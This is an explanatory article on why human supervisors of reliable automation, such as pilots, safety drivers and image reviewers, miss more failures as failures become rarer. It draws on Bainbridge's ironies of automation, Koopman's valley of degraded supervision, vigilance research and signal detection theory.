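# Why human supervision degrades as automation reliability rises

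## What a human supervisor of an automated system is asked to do

A human supervisor of an automated system watches a machine perform a task and stands ready to correct it or take over. Airline pilots do this when the autopilot flies, as do control-room operators in chemical plants, drivers whose cars steer themselves, and employees who check an AI system's output before anyone relies on it. In each case, safety depends on the person catching the machine's errors. Researchers have worried for more than forty years that people do this worst with the most reliable machines, because a machine that rarely fails gives its supervisor little reason to watch and little practice at stepping in.

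In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, the engineer Phil Koopman describes a hypothetical car whose maker advertises that it stops at stop signs by itself, though the driver remains responsible for safety. If the car stopped at only half the signs, the driver would probably not trust it and would either be ready to brake at every sign or switch the feature off. Koopman finds it hard to believe that any driver would brake in time if the car stopped correctly at 999 signs in a row and then tried to drive through the thousandth, because the driver would have stopped paying attention to stop signs long before.

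The story is not based on data, but it shows what the job consists of. The driver first has to notice that the car is not slowing down when it should. The car is not required to give a warning, because this kind of feature relies on the driver to spot the problem unaided. The driver then has to work out whether the car has missed the sign or is only braking later than usual, and whether a truck is coming from the left. Finally, the driver has to take over by pressing the brake hard enough and soon enough. Engineers call a person's resumption of control a takeover, whether or not the machine requested it.

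These tasks take time, which Koopman measures as perception-response time, the interval between when a person could perceive a situation and when they start to respond. At best it is a fraction of a second, but in a complicated situation that needs thought it can easily run to tens of seconds, long enough for the car to have passed through the junction. A supervisor can also fail at any one of the tasks while being good at the others, so a remedy for one may do nothing for the rest. For example, a loud alarm helps a driver who has not noticed a problem but does little for one who has noticed and cannot work out what the car is doing.

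### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made the general case in the five-page *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote mainly about process plants, where control-room operators keep temperatures, flows and pressures within bounds, with some examples from aircraft flight decks. She used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one might expect. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, describe it more sharply as a solution that expands the problem.

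Bainbridge starts with the designer, who may see the human operator as unreliable and inefficient and so want to remove the operator from the system. She thought designers' own errors could be a major source of operating trouble, though she conceded that people who had collected figures were reluctant to publish them. More importantly, designers can automate only what they know how to automate. The operator is left with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that nobody chose to suit human abilities, and the designer may have given little thought to supporting the person who must do them.

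Automation leaves the operator two tasks, monitoring the system and taking over from it (or calling someone more experienced who can). Taking over is hard because something has probably already gone wrong by the time the plant needs a human, so the operator must take unusual actions. Bainbridge argues that this calls for someone more skilled and less busy than average. The operator of an automated plant is likely to be neither, because skills fade without use and correcting one's own clumsy control actions adds to the workload.

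The operator also lacks a current picture of the plant. An operator who is actively controlling a process keeps in mind predictions and decisions about it, which Bainbridge calls "working storage". This picture takes time to build. She reports that operators of manual plants might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to intervene quickly in an automated plant does not have that time and must act on minimal information. Later researchers use the broader term "situation awareness" for a person's current grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next.

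Bainbridge thinks human supervision fails most seriously at monitoring, even though monitoring looks like the easy part. Laboratory studies of vigilance convinced her that nobody can watch a source effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. So an automatic alarm has to detect problems, and someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Operators are poorly suited to this because they do not monitor effectively when the automation has run acceptably for a long time. Managers can require a written log to force attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A controller may also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, which keeps the readings normal until the fault exceeds what it can correct, so the operator first sees the problem when it is already out of control.

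The irony Bainbridge calls more serious is that the plant's owners installed the automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, yet they ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. Where designers can fully specify the decisions, a computer makes them faster than a person and weighs more dimensions against more exact criteria. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the owners installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for this work, the operator has no sound basis for calling a decision unacceptable. Bainbridge concludes that the human monitor has "an impossible task".

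Bainbridge's argument that the supervisor's task is impossible applies fully only where judging the result takes nearly as much skill as producing it. In many jobs, judging is much easier. A driver supervising an automated car could not recompute its estimates of distance and speed, but can see that it is not slowing for a stop sign. One of Bainbridge's own examples comes close to meeting the condition. In a batch process, the variables must follow a particular path over time, so an operator without special training or a special display cannot tell a correct reading from a wrong one.

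Bainbridge's argument ends with training. Operators get plenty of experience in controlling a plant and thinking about it when it raises alarms all day, but almost none when it runs smoothly for months, so they have to acquire that experience some other way. She calls it "perhaps the final irony" that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. She supports her argument with a handful of studies, but she gives no measurements of how quickly supervision declines as systems improve, and she does not claim that automated plants have more accidents than manual ones.

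### Two variables that people confuse

Early in "Ironies of Automation," Bainbridge writes that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution may be. "Advanced" can mean two things here, and much of the later literature also leaves unclear which is meant.

A highly reliable automated system has a low failure rate, meaning it rarely does something that would cause harm unless a person stepped in. The failure rate is counted per mile, hour or item. Reliability is distinct from the degree of automation, which is how much of a task the machine does, from gathering information through choosing an action to carrying it out.

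Reliability and degree of automation can change independently. For example, two cars might use the same camera system, which misses one stop sign in a thousand. When the camera detects a sign, the first car sounds a chime and the driver brakes, while the second car brakes automatically. Both cars detect signs equally reliably, but the second has a higher degree of automation and its driver has much less to do. If engineers improve the camera so that it misses only one sign in ten thousand, reliability rises in both cars, but the degree of automation stays the same.

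Some of the steps Bainbridge describes depend on how reliable the machine is, and others on how much of the task it does. Operators who stop monitoring after a long run without failures are responding to reliability. Operators lose track of the plant's state because the machine controls it, and would do so even if the machine broke down every week. Loss of practice depends on both factors. *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), a review in the journal *Human Factors*, combines the two in what it calls the "automation conundrum". As a system becomes more autonomous, reliable and robust, its operators have less situation awareness and are less likely to take over successfully. Both factors may have this effect, and they often increase together in real products, but an experiment that gives the machine more of the task while holding its failure rate constant is evidence only for the effect of autonomy.

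SAE International, an association of engineers that writes vehicle standards, sorts driving automation into six levels numbered 0 to 5, three of which matter for supervision. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) divides the work between the human and the system as follows.

| | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering and speed | System | System | System |
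| Watching the road | Person, constantly | System | System |
| Noticing that the system cannot cope | Person | System, which issues a request to intervene; the person must also respond to evident faults such as a broken suspension | System |
| Taking over | Person, at once | Person, on request and with enough time to respond | System, which brings the car to a safe state if nobody resumes driving |

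Levels 3 and 4 apply only within operating conditions that the manufacturer sets, such as slow traffic on a motorway. Koopman's stop-sign car is at Level 2. SAE International's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), a one-page chart for the general reader, states that Level 2 users "must constantly supervise these support features". It also states that they are driving even when their feet are off the pedals and they are not steering. Koopman prefers to call them "supervisors", arguing that watching a car drive is very different from driving it.

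Manufacturers assign a feature's automation level according to what they designed it to do, so a higher level does not mean a more reliable car. No set of tests can establish the level conclusively. SAE International states that the levels imply no judgement of performance and no ranking of merit or technical sophistication. Level 4 shuttles, for example, have run on enclosed tracks for decades, while a Level 3 system for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build. Koopman points out that a Level 2 car that crossed a continent without a single intervention would still be a Level 2 car, and its driver would still have had to watch the whole way. Level 2 therefore requires the same constant attention from the driver whether the system is clumsy or very good.

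The rule also works in the other direction. A company that tests a Level 4 design on public roads may employ a safety driver to supervise it and intervene when it errs. SAE International still classes the vehicle as Level 4, because that is the design intent. The person in the seat meanwhile has, as Koopman points out, practically the same job as a Level 2 supervisor. (These are the definitions of 2021. The technically equivalent international text, ISO's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), has the status "to be revised".)

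### Missed failures, and the two questions

The miss rate measures the supervisor's performance. It is the share of the automation's failures that the supervisor does not catch in time. Multiplying the failure rate by the miss rate gives the rate of uncaught failures.

A supervisor might also miss a failure because of automation bias or complacency. Automation bias is accepting a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself, as when a reviewer approves a wrong answer because the software produced it. Complacency is checking an automated system less than its real failure rate warrants. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the empirical studies, notes that researchers have typically treated the two separately.

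Complacency is harder to prove. Koopman calls the driver at the thousandth stop sign complacent, but the stricter definition requires knowing how often the car really fails, and the driver cannot learn that from 999 clean stops. If every sign carries the same independent chance of failure, that record is compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a failure rate as high as one in about 330 signs, and also with a rate of one in a million. A driver who relaxes is assuming that the rate is low, and whether that assumption is careless depends on the true rate.

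This raises two questions, and people often answer the second without having answered the first. The first is whether supervision gets worse as reliability rises, so that the supervisor misses a larger share of failures as they become rarer. Bainbridge and Koopman both say it does. If they are right, the second question is whether supervision gets worse fast enough to make the machine and person together more dangerous than they were before the machine improved.

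Koopman's two cars show that a supervisor can miss a much larger share of failures without the result being any worse. For simplicity, this comparison counts every run stop sign as harmful. Over a thousand signs, the bad car fails 500 times, and its driver catches all but one of those failures, a miss rate of 0.2 per cent. The good car fails once, and its driver, who has stopped watching altogether, misses that failure, a miss rate of 100 per cent. Both drivers therefore let one failure through.

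The more reliable machine is worse overall only if the supervisor of the less reliable one catches almost every failure. Koopman thinks this can happen. In his example, a car that stops by itself at nearly all traffic lights is arguably more dangerous than one that stops at none, because drivers who know the car ignores traffic lights will handle every light themselves.

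## When fewer failures can mean more accidents

A small change in how many failures the bad car's driver missed would have broken the tie between Koopman's two stop-sign cars. The good car would have been safer if that driver had missed three failures out of 500 instead of one, and more dangerous if the driver had missed none.

In symbols, uncaught failures (R) are the failure rate (f) multiplied by the miss rate (m):

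R = f × m(f)

The notation m(f) means that the miss rate depends on how often the machine fails. If it did not, halving the failures would always halve the harm. *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Osyk, 2019) gives the same product for test cars.

R rises as f falls only if m grows by a larger factor than f shrinks. If engineers halve the failure rate, the miss rate has to more than double for R to rise. Suppose a supervisor missed 20 per cent of failures before that improvement and misses 30 per cent after it. The supervisor has become worse at the job, yet uncaught failures have fallen by a quarter. For small changes the condition is d ln m / d ln f < −1, meaning that a 1 per cent fall in the failure rate has to raise the miss rate by more than 1 per cent.

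The miss rate also cannot exceed 100 percent. If a supervisor already misses half of all failures, the rate can at most double, so a machine that fails a tenth as often cuts uncaught failures at least fivefold. A tenfold improvement can increase uncaught failures only if the supervisor missed fewer than one failure in ten before the improvement, and a hundredfold improvement only if the supervisor missed fewer than one in a hundred.

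Because R can never exceed f, any peak in R must end as f falls. Once a new machine's failure rate is lower than the rate at which the old machine's failures got past its supervisor, the new machine is safer even with nobody watching it.

### Three invented supervisors

Whether R has a peak depends on the shape of m(f). This table gives R for three made-up curves, with the miss rate in brackets. Both f and R are counted per 1,000 miles.

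| Failures (f) | Steep curve: m = 1/(1+f²) | Gentle curve: m = 1/(1+√f) | Steep curve with a floor: m = 0.02 + 0.98/(1+f²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 (0.01%) | 9.1 (9%) | 2.0 (2%) |
| 10 | 0.10 (1%) | 2.4 (24%) | 0.30 (3%) |
| 1 | 0.50 (50%) | 0.50 (50%) | 0.51 (51%) |
| 0.1 | 0.10 (99%) | 0.08 (76%) | 0.10 (99%) |

On the steep curve, cutting failures from 10 to 1 makes the car five times as dangerous, because the supervisor goes from missing 1 per cent of failures to missing half. Another tenfold cut returns the accident rate to its original level. On the gentle curve, the supervisor goes from missing a quarter of failures to missing three quarters over the same two cuts, but each cut still makes the car safer. In general, a curve of the form 1/(1+fᵃ) produces a peak in accidents only if a is greater than 1.

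An experimenter who tested people only at 1 failure and at 0.1 failures would see the miss rate rise and uncaught failures fall on all three curves. The experimenter could not tell from those two measurements whether uncaught failures peak at a higher failure rate. Finding a peak would require also testing a machine that fails so often that people catch nearly all of its failures.

In the top row, the steep curve implies that the supervisor of a car that fails every ten miles misses only one failure in 10,000. This is not credible, because even an alert person sometimes glances away or presses the wrong pedal. The third curve therefore assumes that the supervisor misses at least 2 per cent of failures, however often they occur. R still has a peak, but only a local one. As reliability improves, R falls until the car fails about 7 times per 1,000 miles, rises until it fails about once per 1,000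 miles, and then falls continuously. The least reliable car in the column is the most dangerous, with R four times as high as at the peak.

So "danger peaks at intermediate reliability" may be true only within a limited range. Whether an improvement does harm depends on how many failures there were before it. With the floor in place, going from 10 failures to 1 increases uncaught failures, but going from 100 to 1 cuts them by about three quarters.

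R can also stay flat, a case between a peak and a steady fall, if m grows in inverse proportion to f. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, derives this result for a reviewer who weighs the time spent checking against the harm a missed error would cause.

### The valley of degraded supervision

The best-known version of the peak concerns the safety drivers of test vehicles. Koopman and Osyk wanted developers to publish a safety case for road testing, a structured argument that the testing is acceptably safe. It would have to show that the supervisor is alert, can respond in time and handles failures adequately, and that the car's pattern of failures is one a person can supervise. The last requirement is unusual because it concerns the pattern of failures and not only their number.

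They divide the range of failure rates into five regions:

1. The car fails dangerously and often, for example by trying to run off the road every few seconds. The supervisor should stop the test. Koopman and Osyk assume that nobody would take such a car onto a public road.
2. The car fails moderately often. The supervisor stays alert because another failure is likely within seconds or minutes. The main risks are that the supervisor cannot plan and carry out the right response, or grows tired.
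3. The car fails infrequently. The supervisor may lose focus and respond late or wrongly.
4. The car fails very infrequently and detects most of its own failures, so it can prompt even a rather disengaged supervisor to take over.
5. The car essentially never fails. The supervisor is there in case that expectation proves wrong, and it is hard to know how anyone would evaluate such a supervisor.

Koopman and Osyk call the dangerous stretch where failures are infrequent the "valley of degraded supervision". On their account, supervision keeps degrading beyond the valley, but the car and supervisor together become safer again once the car fails so seldom that poor supervision matters less.

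Koopman and Osyk drew their curves from made-up performance data to illustrate the argument, so the valley is a conjecture about how safety drivers behave, not a measurement. In one version, supervision declines steeply, and the supervised test car passes through a stretch where it is less safe than an ordinary car with a human driver. In the other, supervision holds up better and the car can avoid this valley, which they regard as the condition for safe testing.

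The paper leaves out cars that fail every few seconds, although uncaught failures may well be highest among them, as they are on the steep curve with a floor. That is reasonable for a paper about public roads, but it means that the valley is the most dangerous region only among cars that somebody might sensibly test.

Koopman and Osyk think that while the technology is moving from immature to moderately mature, developers should revisit the safety argument as the failure rate falls and become stricter about keeping supervisors vigilant and trained. A developer may feel entitled to relax the rules for the person in the seat as a test car improves, but they think this is exactly wrong at that stage. The need for strictness eases only when the car, without supervision, approaches the safety of a human driver.

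Part of this advice holds even if there is no valley. The supervisor also gets worse on the gentle curve as the car improves, so a company that relaxes the rules adds to the decline. But the case for becoming stricter over time is much weaker on the gentle curve, because halving the miss rate does more good early on. It prevents 1.2 uncaught failures per 1,000 miles when the car fails 10 times in that distance, but only 0.25 when it fails once. On the steep curve, the benefit grows as the car improves, from 0.05 failures prevented when the car fails 10 times to 0.25 when it fails once.

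### Three claims that people run together

Warnings about reliable automation often move through three claims that each need different evidence. The first is that supervisors miss a larger share of failures, the second is that the total number of uncaught failures rises, and the third, which is stronger, is that everyone would be safer if the person did the job without the machine.

If a machine fails less often but the number of uncaught failures rises, the miss rate must have risen. But a higher miss rate does not always mean more uncaught failures, as the gentle curve shows. Even an ideal observer who used all the available evidence would miss a larger share of signals as they became rarer, so a rising miss rate is not surprising by itself.

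A recent experiment on face recognition shows that the miss rate can rise while the number of uncaught failures falls. Face recognition algorithms score how alike two photographs are and declare a match when the score passes a threshold. A stricter threshold produces fewer false matches, in which the photographs show different people. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of faces that four commercial algorithms would have matched. At lenient settings, which produce between one false match in 1,000 comparisons and one in 10,000, the volunteers wrongly accepted about 8.5 per cent of the false matches. At settings a hundred times stricter, they accepted 21 per cent.

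The miss rate rose about two and a half times while the failure rate fell a hundredfold, so uncaught false matches per comparison fell roughly fortyfold. Yet Edakoth and colleagues conclude that stricter settings increase the risk in high-security uses such as law enforcement. For a fixed number of comparisons, their own figures suggest that stricter settings reduce it.

Their warning makes more sense for a search through a large database. An agency that compares one photograph with many others needs a stricter threshold just to keep the chance of a false match per search constant. The failure rate per search has then not fallen, so if reviewers miss two and a half times as large a share of the false matches, uncaught errors per search rise by the same factor. Edakoth and colleagues tested only single pairs, though they expect the decline to carry over to searches. Anyone using the formula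 has to choose first whether to count failures per comparison or per search, because the same machine's failure rate can fall per comparison and stay constant per search.

Whether the supervised machine is worse than an unaided person also depends on how well the person would do alone. Suppose an unaided driver makes 0.3 comparable errors per 1,000 miles. On the steep curve, the supervised car is worse than this driver when it fails once per 1,000 miles, but better when it fails 10 times or 0.1 times. On the gentle curve, it is worse at both 10 failures and 1, even though uncaught failures keep falling as the car becomes more reliable. If the unaided driver made 0.6 errors, the supervised car on the steep curve would be safer at every failure rate, even at the peak.

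Koopman's remark about traffic lights is a claim of this kind. Testing it requires data from people who do the same job both with and without the machine. An experiment that only compares a good machine with a bad one cannot test it, however badly people supervise the good one. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013) reanalysed a breast-cancer screening study in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms both with and without computer support. They estimated how the computer changed each reader's decisions.

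### What the formula leaves out

A single failure rate and a single miss rate average over different kinds of failure. Koopman expects drivers to learn about a car one capability at a time. If it recognises the first 50 or 100 red lights, they relax about red lights, and if it mishandles stop signs, they stay ready to brake at stop signs. A driver may therefore stop watching for failures at a task the car has always done well, even if its overall record is mediocre.

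The mixture of failures also changes as engineers improve the system. Suppose a car has nine easy failures per 1,000 miles, of which the supervisor misses 1 per cent, and one hard failure, which the supervisor misses half the time. The overall miss rate is about 6 per cent. If engineers fix all nine easy failures, the miss rate rises to 50 per cent, although the supervisor is as attentive as before, but uncaught failures fall from 0.59 to 0.50 per 1,000 miles. A similar change in the mixture probably explains the face-recognition result, because the false matches that survived a strict threshold were harder to tell from true ones. The volunteers could not have trusted the algorithms too much, since they never saw the algorithms' verdicts or any information about their accuracy.

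Removing easy failures can raise the share of failures that the supervisor misses, but it can never by itself raise the number of uncaught failures. That number rises only if the supervisor becomes worse at catching the remaining failures or the improvement introduces new ones that are harder to catch. Retraining a machine-learning system can introduce such failures. If an update replaces ten failures that the supervisor misses 1 per cent of the time with two missed half the time, uncaught failures rise from 0.1 to 1 on average.

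The same effect can occur with an automatic supervisor, where boredom plays no part. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli studied a self-driving vehicle whose controller had an automatic monitor to trigger emergency action. They found that improving the controller could make the monitor less effective, and that further training could make the controller safer on its own but the whole vehicle less safe. Testers therefore can't rely on measuring the monitor's miss rate once and multiplying it by the failure rate of each new version of the controller.

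A related mistake is to multiply two error rates from separate tests. If a computer and a doctor each miss 5 per cent of tumours and their misses are independent, both will miss one tumour in 400. If the same tumours are difficult for both, they may both miss as many as one in 20. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, a case study of X-ray reading for cancer, therefore centres its model on the correlation between human and machine errors. In the formula, m has to be the share of the machine's failures that the supervisor misses, not the supervisor's general error rate.

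The formula also counts every uncaught failure equally, whether it scrapes a kerb or kills a pedestrian. If engineers fix nine failures that scrape kerbs but leave one failure to see pedestrians, R improves far more than safety does. The formula also treats each failure as either caught or missed, but a driver who brakes half a second late may turn a fatal crash into a minor one. R also omits the harm supervisors do by stepping in when the machine was right.

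Finally, R is a rate, so the number of accidents also depends on how much people use the machine. If uncaught failures fall from 0.5 to 0.1 per 1,000 miles but drivers use the system for ten times as many miles, the total doubles. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper about institutions that must review whatever people submit, argues that undetected errors in AI-written documents likewise increase if volume grows faster than the error rate falls. Naito adds that volume can raise the miss rate too, since reviewers with more documents but no more time must skip some or skim them all. He cites the Japan Patent Office as an example of how fast volume can grow. It received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's figure, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

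However, if drivers would have covered those extra miles anyway, unaided and with more errors, the roads are safer even though accidents involving the automated system have doubled.

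## Why people miss rare events

Whether uncaught failures peak depends on how steeply the miss rate climbs as failures become rarer. Psychologists have studied missed signals since the 1940s, mostly in experiments without automation, and have found two effects that are easy to confuse. The vigilance decrement means that people detect a smaller share of rare signals the longer they keep watch. A guard watching a camera feed catches a smaller share of intruders in the second hour than in the first. The prevalence effect means that people detect a smaller share of targets when targets are rarer. A guard at a site with one intruder a month misses a larger share than a guard at a site with one an hour, even if both have just come on shift.

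Only the prevalence effect depends directly on reliability, because the vigilance decrement can occur while the failure rate stays the same. Supervisors of reliable machines are likely to experience both, since they keep long watches during which very little happens.

### Mackworth's clock

The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a laboratory stand-in for a radar screen at the request of the Royal Air Force. People watched a pointer move round a clock face in steady steps and reported the occasional double step. In results he published in 1948, accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half-hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. According to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had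 no effect.

Other laboratories found similar declines. In three sets of results collected in 1963, each with about 30 signals an hour, detection fell from roughly 85 to 75 per cent in one set and from around 70 to just over 50 per cent in the other two. People who had watched for one or two hours still caught at least half of the signals, so the decline is milder than Bainbridge's half-hour limit suggests.

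### Sensitivity and criterion

A watcher who reports fewer signals may have become worse at telling signals from noise or more reluctant to report when unsure. Signal detection theory separates these two possibilities.

Suppose an inspector checks items one at a time. Each item leaves an impression of how faulty it looks, but the impressions vary by chance, so a sound item sometimes looks faulty and a faulty one sometimes looks sound. The inspector calls an item faulty if the impression is stronger than some cut-off, known as the criterion. Calling a faulty item sound is a miss, and calling a sound item faulty is a false alarm. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impression left by faulty items and the average left by sound ones, measured in standard deviations.

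If d′ is 3 and the criterion lies halfway between the averages for sound and faulty items, the inspector misses 7 per cent of faulty items and raises a false alarm on 7 per cent of sound ones. Under a stricter criterion, false alarms fall and misses rise, although the inspector can tell faulty items from sound ones as well as before.

Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether people's sensitivity or their criterion changes during a long watch. That year Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory reported that the criterion became stricter while sensitivity held steady, but Jane Mackworth and a colleague reported a loss of sensitivity. Raja Parasuraman concluded in 1979 that sensitivity falls only when items arrive quickly and the watcher has to compare each one with a remembered standard. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues found some loss of sensitivity in the great majority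 of the 138 experimental conditions it covered.

Thomson and colleagues objected in 2016 that many of these tasks are too easy to show whether people lose sensitivity or adopt a stricter criterion. A stricter criterion should reduce both hits and false alarms, but when false alarms are already near zero, only hits can fall noticeably, so the change looks like lost sensitivity. When the experimenters added decoys that resembled the targets and compared only the responses to targets and decoys, they found a stricter criterion and no loss of sensitivity. *The vigilance decrement* criticizes Thomson and colleagues for ignoring large parts of the older literature.

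A third possibility is that the watcher has stopped looking for a while. Data from a large study with an attention test seemed to show a loss of sensitivity, but once researchers allowed for such lapses in their analysis, they found evidence of lapses instead. This matters for supervision because someone who has stopped looking can miss a failure of any size, including the most obvious ones, which a person with a stricter criterion would still notice.

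### Why watching is hard to keep up

Explanations of the decrement fall into two broad groups. Underload theories attribute it to monotony, which lets attention drift to other thoughts, while overload theories attribute it to the effort of watching, which drains a limited pool of mental resources. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* points out that early underload theories could not explain why people find these tasks effortful, tiring and stressful, though later versions based on mind wandering can. Another review, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, cites experiments in which more demanding tasks produced a larger decrement, as overload theories predict. Mackworth's telephone call fits underload theories better, since it is hard to see how a conversation would restore drained mental resources.

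The two explanations lead to opposite advice, because a bored supervisor needs more to do and an exhausted one needs less. *The vigilance decrement* concludes that each is partly right and that several causes often operate at once.

Another explanation is that only people's expectations change. They may begin a watch by overestimating how common signals are, and report fewer as they learn the real rate. Craig's 1978 analysis of 30 published studies strongly supported this. If he is right, the prevalence effect accounts for part of the vigilance decrement.

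Peter Hancock's *In Search of Vigilance* (2013) disputes that the vigilance decrement is a fact about human capacity. Hancock calls it an "invigilant" increment that appears when people are forced to monitor. He suggests that modern technical settings create the phenomenon psychologists then study, and he calls it "iatrogenic", the medical term for illness caused by treatment. On this view the problem comes from the task, so selecting better monitors or urging them to try harder would not address the cause.

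Mackworth's failure to improve performance by urging people on is consistent with that. A 2019 experiment with jumping spiders complicates the explanation. The spiders' detection rate fell from 57 to 40 per cent over about twelve minutes, more steeply than the human volunteers' rate, so the decline is not unique to people. But an experimenter had imposed the task on the spiders too.

### An ideal inspector

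A person who misses more faults as they become rarer may be behaving reasonably. If one item in a thousand is faulty, an item that looks slightly suspicious is almost certainly sound, so an inspector who flagged every such item would mostly be wrong.

Signal detection theory gives the best possible policy. Suppose that a miss and a false alarm are equally costly, so that the inspector should call an item faulty whenever it is more likely to be faulty than sound. Let p be the share of faulty items, and let x be the strength of the impression, on a scale where sound items average 0 and faulty ones average d′. If both kinds vary by one standard deviation in the usual bell-shaped way, the odds that an item is faulty are

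p/(1 − p) × exp(d′x − d′²/2)

The criterion should be set where these odds are even, at x = d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/d′, so it becomes stricter as p falls. For an inspector with d′ = 3, the results are as follows.

| Faulty items | Criterion | Miss rate | Uncaught faults per 1,000 items | False alarms per 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.50 | 7% | 33 | 33 |
| 10% | 2.23 | 22% | 22 | 12 |
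| 1% | 3.03 | 51% | 5 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 3.80 | 79% | 0.8 | 0.07 |

The inspector misses a larger share of faults at every step, from nearly none to four in five, but sees equally well throughout and makes the best use of the evidence. The number of uncaught faults still falls at every step. (Between the first two rows it stays level for a while, and is about one per thousand higher when 40 per cent of items are faulty, but no machine worth supervising has a fault rate near that.) A rational shift of criterion therefore explains a rising miss rate without producing a peak in danger at intermediate reliability.

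A peak in the number of missed faults requires withdrawn attention, lost skill or some other change beyond a rational shift in the criterion. Suppose a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. When 1 per cent of items are faulty, the ideal inspector sets the criterion at 1.50 and misses 7 per cent of faults, so each 1,000 items produce 0.7 missed faults and 66 false alarms. If faults fall to 0.1 per cent and the inspector adjusts the criterion rationally, 0.2 faults per 1,000 items get through. But if the inspector stops looking because faults are so rare, all of them get through, which is 1 per 1,000 items, compared with 0.7 when faults were more common.

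Real supervisors usually face unequal consequences of this kind, and they probably cannot adjust to them at will. *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, a Scientific American account of the prevalence research, says that people have "surprisingly little voluntary control" over how they respond to rarity, even when they know that the target matters.

### Rare targets in visual search

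In Mackworth's experiments each signal appeared only briefly, so a moment's inattention was enough to miss it. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) removed this difficulty by leaving each image on the screen until the volunteers answered. The volunteers looked for tools among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures of other objects, much as a baggage screener looks for weapons. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when 1 per cent of the images did.

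In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff repeated the experiment with twenty young adults and simpler pictures. Participants who could not change their first answer missed 10 per cent of tools when half the images contained one, 19 per cent when one in ten did, and 31 per cent when one in fifty did.

In both experiments, volunteers missed fewer tools per 1,000 images as tools became rarer. The number fell from 35 to 3 in Wolfe's experiment and from 50 to 19 to 6 in Fleck and Mitroff's. These changes are in the same direction as the ideal inspector's, but smaller.

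Fleck and Mitroff also let half of their volunteers press a key to reverse their previous answer. With that option, miss rates were 4, 10 and 10 per cent, and the effect of prevalence was no longer statistically significant. The volunteers had often seen the tool but had already pressed the "absent" key out of habit. Such slips do not explain the effect in general, because it remained when Wolfe's group offered the same option in a harder search, for guns and knives in realistic baggage images. A driver also cannot go back and correct the mistake after the car has run a stop sign.

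Experts also miss rare events. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months, keeping cancers near 1 per cent of cases. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases, half of them with cancer, in one laboratory session and missed 12 per cent. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. The radiologists also knew in the laboratory that they were in a study, so the settings differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should if anything have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

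In *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, people missed more of whichever target type was rarer, even though the total number of targets stayed the same. General drowsiness cannot explain this, because it would affect both types. The result supports Koopman's expectation that drivers relax about one capability of a car at a time.

The sharpest decline in detection comes from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players search luggage for 78 illegal items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92 per cent of items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. The miss rate was therefore about nine times as high for the rarest items. With a difference this large, total misses could peak at an intermediate frequency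 instead of falling steadily as items become rarer. If these averages held at the two cut-offs, players would overlook an item 0.8 times per 1,000 searches at a frequency of 1 per cent and 1.1 times at 0.15 per cent. A peak is less likely than this calculation suggests, because most of the common items were more frequent than 1 per cent and most of the rare ones less frequent than 0.15 per cent.

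### Attempts to remove the effect

Researchers have since found the prevalence effect in searches for road hazards, skin lesions and moving objects. But *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy.

Removing the effect has proved difficult. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that worked was interrupting the search with bursts of frequent targets and feedback, which also increased false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists later failures. Showing people which parts of the image they had not yet looked at did not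 make them search more thoroughly. Filming them improved detection overall but left the gap between rare and common targets unchanged.

Taylor and colleagues eliminated the prevalence effect by asking people to pick the item that most resembled the target, instead of asking whether a target was there. However, this method produces a suspect in every image. Another team therefore added a second question, whether the suspect really was a target, and the effect came back. Becker and colleagues reduced the effect by scattering artificial targets through the task, a method that airport security already uses. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards can also help.

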